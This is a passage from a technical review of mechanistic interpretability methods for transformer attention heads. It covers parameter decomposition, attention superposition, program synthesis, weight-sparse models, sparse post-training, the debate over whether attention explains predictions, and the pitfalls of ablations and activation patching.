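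One pair can also act in several heads at once. Suppose a query part responds with strength 4 at the current token and a key part responds with strength 3 at an earlier one. If the bracketed number is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair adds 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to the first head's score and 4 × 3 × 0.2 = 2.4 to the second's. Removing the query part would lower both scores.

### A previous-token rule that several heads share

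Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the second layer, whose heads are numbered 1.0 to 1.5 because counting starts at zero. VPD left 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use in that layer, which gives 720 possible pairs per head. Head 1.1 is a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before. Several other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, but less strongly.

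The largest query part, number 316, and the largest key part, number 329, matter on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, respectively. Both have their biggest slice in head 1.1 but substantial slices in other heads. In several heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. This pattern fits a previous-token rule. If both parts respond at a fairly steady level regardless of the tokens, their contribution to the score varies only with distance, through $R_{s-d}$.

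The ablation supports this. Removing query part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part made no visible difference to the average. Part 316 also interacts with other key parts, so the researchers separately removed only its interaction with key part 329. In the prompts they examined, attention to recent tokens again disappeared across the heads. Cao and colleagues had a comparable result within a single head of GPT-2 small, head 4.11, where editing pieces of the query and key weights weakened previous-token attention.

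The heads seem to fetch different information from the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read, giving more weight to directions along which real data vary. The overlap was about what random matrices would give, or a little lower. This suggests why several heads might share the rule. Each head in this model can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 directions, so several heads with the same attention pattern can carry more of the previous token forward than one head could. The evidence that the heads fetch different information is weak, as the researchers say, because the overlap differs only slightly from chance.

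Some of the sharing may come from the method, because training penalizes every part in use. When several heads read the same direction, describing them with one part incurs a smaller penalty than describing them with several. The result shows that the heads respond to a common signal and that removing it affects them together, but not that they depend on one another.

### Punctuation and "it is"

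Two other pairs in the same layer show how much the degree of sharing can vary:

| Behaviour | Query part responds to | Key part responds to | Where the pair acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Almost every token | Almost every token | Most heads, strongest in 1.1 |
| Syntax boundary | Almost every token | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Nearly all heads, at different distances |
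| "It is" | Linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" | "It" | Mainly 1.3, a little in 1.5 |

The syntax-boundary pair reuses query part 316 with a different key part, which matters on 16% of tokens. Heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 1.4 can attend to much more distant ones. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't trace how later layers use it.

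The "it is" pair is more selective. Its query part responds to most linking verbs but usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or a similar word, because otherwise it has no key part to interact with. A second key part responds most to "there" and covers phrases such as "there is". The rule is crude, so a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

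The first two behaviours rely on a part that is active almost all the time. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader raised the concern that the method seems to depend on parts that matter on few tokens, while the most important circuits may be used on many. Part 316 shows that VPD can find a part that is almost always active. It is less clear whether VPD could separate several such parts, since training would have few tokens where one is needed and the others are not.

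### Whether this is attention superposition

On 4 May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The next day, Goodfire announced in its *Paper Summary* that VPD could identify attention algorithms even when they are spread across heads. These statements don't conflict, because they concern different things.

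Bushnaq and colleagues claim that one computation can run through several heads, and they have an intervention that affects those heads together. They avoid calling this superposition, a word they reserve for a layer that carries out more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. They don't claim to have shown that, and their three worked cases come from a layer with six heads. The layer has far more than six parts, but a single behaviour can use several of them. The "it is" behaviour, for example, needs at least a query part and a key part, along with whatever value and output parts move the information.

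Luger and colleagues care less about the number of behaviours than about whether they are hidden. The previous-token rule fails their test because it is plainly visible in head 1.1's attention map. Olah, a co-author of Elhage and colleagues' paper, has argued that heads can exhibit superposition, but he has also called previous-token heads an especially clear case of one behaviour in one head. In the Goodfire model, that description isn't wrong about head 1.1, but it is incomplete because the same rule also acts in neighbouring heads.

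Anthropic's researchers sounded more confident a year earlier, when Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". Jermyn and Luger co-authored both papers. The earlier evidence was statistical and showed that features able to use several heads described a layer more efficiently. The later paper requires a specific, identifiable behaviour as evidence.

The syntax-boundary pair may be the best place to look for one. It acts in nearly every head of its layer, including 1.1, where attention to the previous token dominates and could hide it. Bushnaq and colleagues can already calculate the pair's contribution in each head. Researchers could remove only the weak contributions, in heads that appear to do something else. If this made the model worse at closing brackets, the result would come close to the hidden behaviour Luger and colleagues describe. To meet the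 stricter definition as well, researchers would have to find more than six separate behaviours in the layer.

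## Replacing heads with programs and training models to be readable

A correct description of an attention head should be able to replace the head. The copy-suppression study tested this in part, by keeping only what its description of head 10.7 covered. A stricter test replaces the head's own attention weights with weights computed from the description. This requires a description precise enough to run, such as a computer program.

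### Python programs for attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write programs for all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They recorded each head's attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and gave the language model a summary of the largest 2.5% of the attention weights. The language model then wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a complete attention pattern. The function could use standard tools for parsing English, but it had no access to the internal vectors of the model under study. The language model could revise the function after one round of feedback on its best and worst predictions. Producing all the programs cost about 150 dollars.

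To score a program's pattern $\hat A$ against the real pattern $A$, Hayes and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{d,s} \min(A_{ds}, \hat A_{ds})}{\sum_{d,s} \max(A_{ds}, \hat A_{ds})}$$

Each row of both patterns sums to 1, so if a program puts a share $m$ of the attention on the wrong tokens, its score is $(1-m)/(1+m)$. A score of 70% means that about 18% of the attention is misplaced.

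Hayes and colleagues tried all of a model's programs on each of its heads. The best match was usually a program written for a different head, which happened for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. The best program's score averaged 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, though the paper's appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, whose tokens can also attend to later tokens, had the worst matches.

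Many of the winning programs attend mainly to the first token, so their scores are easy to misread. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 95% of positions and to an apostrophe at the other 5%. A program that always attends to the first token scores $0.95/1.05$, or about 90%, but misses everything useful the head does.

### Running a model on programs

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads' attention patterns with the programs' output, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. The model's own values and output matrices still determined what each head moved, so the experiment tests only how well the programs describe where heads attend. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks held up until 30–40% of heads had been replaced.

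One baseline for these figures is to replace heads with programs from the wrong category, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. Deleting the same heads is a fairer baseline, because a wrong program can activate a head that was largely inactive and attending to an attention sink, which may do more harm than removing the head. On perplexity, programs from the right category beat deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama they did so only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

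On the benchmarks, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 or a third in TinyLlama had been deleted or replaced. In those two models, the 30–40% figure is weak evidence that the programs describe the heads correctly, because the models could mostly work without those heads. Hayes and colleagues also conclude that programs and deletion are interchangeable for the most removable heads, and that the programs' advantage comes from heads replaced later.

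A program can also match a pattern for the wrong reason. In simple stories, "attend to the subject" and "attend to the latest name" will often pick the same token, and replacement can't distinguish two rules that agree on all the test texts. Hayes and colleagues measure how each replacement affects the model, which addresses the general worry about treating attention patterns as explanations. The benchmarks also help because their questions differ from the stories. Even a perfect replacement would show only that a rule is good enough for the model to use, not which features make the head follow it. Many heads also score below 60%, and many high-scoring programs are very simple.

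Researchers can translate small models that perform simple tasks more completely. Bakalova (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, describes rewriting whole transformers as short programs in a language whose operations imitate a transformer's. *Weights to Code* (2026) changes the architecture to make this easier, then checks whether each head fits a simple pattern, such as always attending a fixed number of positions back.

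### Rules made from a model's features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, built their descriptions from features instead of text. They trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when each output feature is active. A rule combines a feature $f_q$ at the current token with a feature $f_k$ at an earlier one. If $u$ is the direction that detects the output feature, the rule depends on two numbers:

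$$\text{attention score} = f_q^\top W_{QK} f_k, \qquad \text{value score} = u^\top W_V f_k$$

When both are positive, the pair forms a skip-gram rule, which extends the skip-trigrams of one-layer models to features. For example, one first-layer feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. The input SAE has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues ranked only 10,000 of them. They kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 best query features for each.

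An absence rule describes what keeps a feature off. Another first-layer feature is normally active at "com" in a web address, where the head attends to "://". If "twitter" also appears, it matches "com" more strongly than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079) and takes attention away from "://". The value score for "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so the feature stays off. Someone who read only the texts that activate the feature would probably label it "web addresses" and miss the exception.

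Friedman and colleagues checked such rules by adding distracting words to the start of texts. The more copies they added, the weaker the feature became. In the first layer, more than a quarter of features had a possible distractor, and the share grew in later layers. They also found a few counting rules, such as one that tends to make a feature stronger when "games" has appeared several times.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although features in later layers needed more rules and fitted them less closely. The test was fairly easy because it covered only whether a feature was on or off, and compared the feature's strongest examples with random texts where it was off. Such a sample rarely includes near misses, which would reveal a rule that is too broad.

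These rules come from the head's own weights, so they reveal more about why it attends where it does than a Python program does. But Friedman and colleagues used them to predict features and didn't put them back into the model. They also assumed that the same feature attracts attention and activates the output. This assumption fails for a previous-token head, which attends by position but moves information about the word.

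### Training with most weights set to zero

Another option is to train a model that needs less simplifying. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. They forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each part of a head connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

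They then tested 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average. These circuits are made of parts much smaller than heads, namely single neurons, single coordinates of a head's queries, keys or values, and single connections to the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary one with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's parts badly damaged performance on the task.

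#### One attention circuit in full

Python strings can start with a single or a double quote and must end with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and nine connections. The first MLP writes two numbers at the opening quote. The first, $p$, is positive for either kind of quote. The second, $t$, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses $p$ as its key and $t$ as its value, and its query at the last token is a positive constant $c$. Leaving out fixed scaling factors,

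$$\text{score}_{ds} = c\,p_s, \qquad \text{output}_d = \sum_s A_{ds}\, t_s$$

If the opening quote scores 6 and the other 19 tokens score 0, the quote receives 95.5% of the attention. If $t$ is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the output is 0.955 or −0.955, and the model uses its sign to choose which quote to write. This explanation covers both where the head reads and what it moves, down to individual weights. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also have other uses.

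A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the earlier tokens, and a later head uses an attention sink as a threshold for that average. The average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 50 tokens give 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens.

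Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would mislead the model, and the lists did so even when the whole model was running. Such lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting mistakes on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than finding a small circuit with a low loss.

#### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect them to match frontier models, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says that having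 to pretrain a special model is a downside, but that they accept it because it makes the circuits so clean.

The benefit may extend beyond the 20 tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a much larger fraction than in dense models.

### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

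A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that searching for the smallest circuit can change how the model works. One task was to continue sentences such as "when rita went to the woods," with "she" or "he". In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head has no queries or keys left, so it attends equally to every token, and the circuit leaves out the attention pattern it should explain. The circuit still gets the answer right because the head's remaining values are strong on names and close to zero elsewhere.

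The search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "when" had to follow sentences about women and "is" had to follow sentences about men. This circuit had about 30 nodes, while the real task needed only about 10, so a larger size gives some warning that a circuit isn't a real mechanism. But a method that finds only real mechanisms shouldn't find a circuit for a nonsense task.

In another task, the right pronoun depended on the gender of the first of two names. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, and many of the resulting circuits instead predicted the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

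*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* attributes unfaithful circuits to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Its experiments used two-layer models and mostly set removed parts to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the circuits less faithful. One commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to remove, as parameter decomposition does.

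Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations are an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. The criticism applies less to their hand-traced examples, because the quote circuit includes the query and key that direct attention, and they used the bracket circuit to correctly predict errors in the unpruned model.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Even a faithful circuit in a sparse model may not exist in a dense one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge translates the dense model's internal vectors into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models that switch from one to the other partway through the layers, and rewarded predictions close to the dense model's.

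In one test, researchers gave a string that began with a double quote to a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. They changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its single-quote value and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

The quote result shows that the dense model stores the quote type in a form the bridge can find, and that it uses this information. It doesn't show that the dense model's heads find the opening quote in the same way as the sparse model's heads do, because the change affected the stored information and not where the heads attend. Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary. They suggest saving computation by training bridged sparse models only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

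### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, stayed closer to ordinary models by starting from trained ones. They added an on–off gate to every connection between two tokens:

$$h_d = W_O \sum_s g_{ds}\, A_{ds}\, W_V x_s, \qquad P(g_{ds} = 1) = \sigma(q_d^\top k_s)$$

Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss near a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

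GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. These are perplexity increases of roughly 2% and 4%, much smaller than those from weight sparsity. At most positions, a GPT-2 head now reads from no token, which an ordinary softmax doesn't allow. Many of the closed connections were therefore probably attention sinks or small weights on irrelevant tokens, which makes the reduction less surprising than it sounds.

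Circuits became smaller too. On a task with a repeated string of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original model. The nine heads also had clearer induction patterns. Across all the tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs for "The opposite of 'large' is". In their model, five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. They see this as consistent with the study of opposites in Claude, although the "opposite" features in their model acted mainly on the keys instead of the queries.

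The extra training may have moved work between heads, so the nine copying heads may not be the ones that mattered most before. Draye and colleagues also train the new model to match the original's predictions, which keeps the two models close, but two models can make the same predictions in different ways. Testing those nine heads in the original GPT-2 would show more directly whether the sparse circuit was already there. The researchers advise against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

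### Values that answer yes or no

Gates simplify which tokens a head attends to but leave its values as hard to interpret as before. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) changes the values and leaves the attention pattern alone. Each value passes through a sigmoid, $v_s = \sigma(W_V x_s)$, so every entry lies between 0 and 1 and can act as a detector for some property of the token. Two training penalties encourage the entries to be off most of the time and to stay close to 0 or 1.

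Without the limit, the model could satisfy the first penalty by making all the values tiny and $W_O$, which is unconstrained, correspondingly large. This would leave the head's output unchanged. Oskin had first tried to make each head's output readable as tokens, but the values then stopped depending on the text.

In models with 125 million parameters, between 38% and 62% of the value entries varied with the text and were usually close to 0 or 1. About half of these had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abstract words like "mind", "love" and "idea". Each of the rest responded to unrelated things. Limiting every head lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 25.4% to 21.4% with only the first penalty and to 23.1% with both. A model with nine limited and three ordinary heads per layer failed to train.

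Oskin also combined a variant of these heads, whose values are explicit "A and B" or "A and not B" operations, with MLPs in which a quarter or half of the units perform similar named operations. The table compares these models on LAMBADA after one and two passes through the training data:

| Model | Accuracy, one pass | Perplexity, one pass | Accuracy, two passes | Perplexity, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
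| Ordinary | 25.4% | 109.4 | 27.5% | 78.1 |
| Readable, a quarter of MLP units named | 24.7% | 115.7 | 26.4% | 98.2 |
| Readable, half of MLP units named | 26.1% | 109.9 | 26.2% | 94.6 |

Oskin interprets these results as showing parity, since each model comes from one training run and the differences in accuracy are small. But the gap in perplexity grew from at most 6% after one pass to more than 20% after two, so a real disadvantage may appear with longer training. The attention in the combined models was also less readable, with 64–69% of its value entries nearly constant.

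Oskin proposes building readable models instead of explaining existing ones, so the work offers no way to interpret ordinary models. The design also leaves the queries and keys unchanged, on the grounds that anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it. Researchers would still need a method such as QK attribution to explain why a head attends where it does.

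## When an account based on attention explains a model's behaviour

Attention patterns are easy to plot, but researchers have argued since 2019 about what the plots explain. The argument began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running state from each word to the next. Many had one attention layer on top, and papers often showed its weights as a heatmap over the words to explain the model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these heatmaps could be trusted as explanations.

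### The 2019 dispute

In the models they studied, each word $t$ has a hidden state $h_t$, which the network computes by reading the text in both directions. The attention layer gives the words weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to 1. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction.

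"Attention is not Explanation" compares how attention ranks the words in a text with how two measures of importance rank them. The first measure is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word, and the second is how much it changes when the word is deleted. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention and the first measure had an average τ of 0.37, so they put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, τ was about 0.65.

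To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights emphasised "waste". An alternative set emphasised "was" instead, but the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights on this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

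The formula shows how this can happen. If $\theta \cdot h_t$ is the same for every word, the weights make no difference, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that number. A network that reads in both directions can cause this by recording "this review is negative" at many words, including "was". Jain and Wallace suspected something similar, because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. There were exceptions, such as medical records, where a few words strongly indicate diabetes. Moving attention away from those words changed positive predictions.

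Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no model had produced the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed a trained model's attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A review with 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it isn't surprising that the search succeeded. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

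In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by training models with equal attention weights on every word. Performance barely fell on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets. They then trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied from that change alone. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

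Another test asked whether the weights were useful outside the model that had learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
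|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial model in the last row answers their own objection. They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible:

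$$\text{loss} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the second model's attention weights further from the original's. At suitable settings, the weights clearly differed and the second model still classified texts about as well as the original. So a real model can compute alternative weights, though these differed less from the original's than those from Jain and Wallace's search. They were also much less useful than the original weights to the simple network on three of the four tasks.

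The two papers agreed on more of the facts than their titles suggest, but they differed on what "explanation" requires. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some definitions require only a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a person, and that finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first. They accepted that faithful explanations face a problem when very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. A heatmap of attention weights can therefore be plausible and still be poor evidence of what caused the prediction.

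### What carries over to transformers

In transformers too, the vector at a token can contain information from any earlier token after the first layer, so a token that receives a large attention weight may not be where the information came from. For example, a head in Claude attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had written a feature for Zambia there.

A head's output also doesn't determine its weights. Suppose three tokens have the one-number values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves this in general for texts with more tokens than a head's values have independent directions. If the rows of $T$ are what the head would write from each of $n$ tokens, the weights can change in

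$$n - \operatorname{rank}(T)$$

independent directions without changing the output. A head of dimension 64 reading 1,000 tokens has at least 936 such directions.

Not all of these changes give weights that a softmax could produce. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) adds the condition that the weights still sum to 1, which removes at most one direction. The weights must also stay positive. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change is always allowed, but if most weights are close to zero, the alternatives may be almost identical to the original. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also requires that the head could have computed the new weights from its queries and keys, which is close to what Wiegreffe and Pinter required of an adversary.

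The recorded weights are still correct, since researchers read them directly instead of inferring them from the output, and the term $A_{ds} W_{OV} x_s$ is exactly what the head added from that source. But the results undermine the inference that if a head attended to a token, the model's output depended on it. Attention can affect the output even when $A_{ds}$ is small, and a large $A_{ds}$ can have little effect, as is usually the case at an attention sink.

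That further step requires an intervention. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) treat attention maps as a source of hypotheses and ablation as the way to test them. Researchers also need to check that the intervention changed the attention, because otherwise an unchanged answer might mean only that it had failed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes experiments on GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT models that confirm that 16–24% of the attention has moved before testing whether behaviour changes as predicted.

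### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuit research relies on interventions, but it has its own version of the 2019 problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied MLPs that compute Boolean functions, which were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because more than one algorithm fitted and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

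Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about hand-made attention weights is weaker here because each competing circuit consists of parts that the trained network contains. But researchers have to ablate everything else to run a circuit alone, so its success in isolation doesn't show that the intact network relies on it. It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models, where nobody can list all the candidates. Larger networks have more possible circuits, although richer tasks give researchers more ways to tell them apart.

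Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several accounts may serve equally well for predicting and controlling a model, but the usual tests are too weak to single out one as the account of how the model arrives at its answer.

#### The choice of ablation

One of those tests is faithfulness, which compares the circuit alone with the full model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that the scores depend heavily on seemingly unimportant details of the ablation. Researchers can remove whole components or only the connections between them, and can replace what they remove with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues concluded that a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines the task the circuit must perform.

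For example, the indirect-object circuit's 87% score comes from mean ablation, which replaces the other heads' outputs with their averages. These averages keep the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. If the outputs were replaced with zeros, the circuit would also have to recover whatever the other heads contribute to the grammar. Neither ablation is wrong, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret the score.

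A circuit that holds up under several ablations is better supported than one with a high score under a single ablation. Kadem and Zheng add that ablation tests usually assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present, an assumption that self-repair violates.

### When a successful patch misleads

An intervention can change a model's answer as predicted and still point to the wrong mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this happens with patches that copy only certain directions of an internal vector from one run to another.

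A two-number example shows the problem. Let the internal vector be $(x, 0)$, where $x$ is 1 or −1 depending on the input, and let the model's output be the second number. The first number records the input, but nothing reads it. The second is read, but it is always 0. Now run the model with $x = -1$, and patch in the part of the $x = 1$ vector that lies along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$(-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1)$$

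The output changes from 0 to 1 because the patch uses information from an unread direction to activate a normally dormant one. This makes $v$ appear to be where the model stores and uses $x$. Copying the whole vector shows that this is wrong, because $(1,0)$ gives an output of 0.

Makelov and colleagues found this in real models too, on the indirect-object task and in the recall of facts. In a reply published in 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. They dispute how often such patches mislead, but the arithmetic above remains possible.

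The line-breaking study of Claude is less exposed to this problem because researchers edited the model's character count by moving between average activations from real text. A direction that never varies on real text has the same value in all of those averages, so the edit can't activate it. An experiment that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output could still pick one that never varies on real text.

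### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Researchers can't easily compare methods when each study uses different tasks and scores. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. The methods that did best either estimate each component's effect or learn which components to keep. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search did best on this part. It learns a direction from labelled examples and is one of the methods Makelov and colleagues had criticised. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the hidden vector.

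The benchmark makes results comparable by applying the same tests to every method. A high score means that a circuit did well under the benchmark's interventions, but other circuits might do well under them too.

### Predicting ablations without performing them

Interventions also take work, because each one needs a suitable second prompt. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, a method designed to work without interventions. It runs the model once, holds the attention weights and MLP activations at their values from that run, and traces credit for the answer backwards. It divides the credit that reaches a head among the tokens the head attended to, and then among the earlier components that contributed to the head's queries, keys and values.

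To estimate how much an earlier component $k$ affects where a later head attends, Chen and colleagues calculate

$$\text{strength} = \operatorname{std}_s\!\left(\frac{x_d^\top W_{QK}\, c_{k,s}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $c_{k,s}$ is what the component wrote at position $s$ and the standard deviation runs over all source positions. Only the spread counts, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. A component that adds 5 at each of four positions has a strength of 0, while one that adds 2 at a single position and nothing at the other three has a strength of 0.87.

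Researchers compared estimates of components' importance with ablations in Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one component's output at a time from the input to either later attention layers or later MLPs, and measured the rise in perplexity on ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. The estimates therefore rank components by importance well, although a rank correlation doesn't show that they predict the size of an effect.

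On the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues checked whether UNPACK recovers connections that path patching had established. When tracing back from the name-movers' queries, UNPACK found S-inhibition heads every time, with a median rank of 1. When tracing back from their keys, it found S-inhibition heads in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. This difference matches the original finding that S-inhibition heads act on the queries. UNPACK also found the expected inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys in at least 95% of cases.

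These rankings leave out the model's first layer, which contains two of the circuit's three duplicate-token heads. Components in that layer received high credit on every prompt, even when the task was absent. Chen and colleagues found this by running matched prompts in which no name repeats. On these prompts, the circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while credit in the first layer hardly changed. The researchers compare the first layer to a bias term, which contributes to the answer without responding to the task.

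UNPACK can show researchers where to intervene, but to distinguish constant contributions from relevant ones, they still needed a second set of prompts and a circuit that earlier interventions had mapped. Most behaviours don't have a mapped circuit.

### What researchers want from an explanation

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these problems. Some still aim for a complete account of a network, which was the original ambition of mechanistic interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a passage in which Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in models that don't exist yet. A circuit for one known task can't help people anticipate such problems.

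Goodfire's parameter decomposition continues this line of research. A decomposition that fully passed the method's adversarial test would rule out many circuits that look faithful only under one convenient ablation, but the current one is far from passing fully.

#### Studying the network's own units

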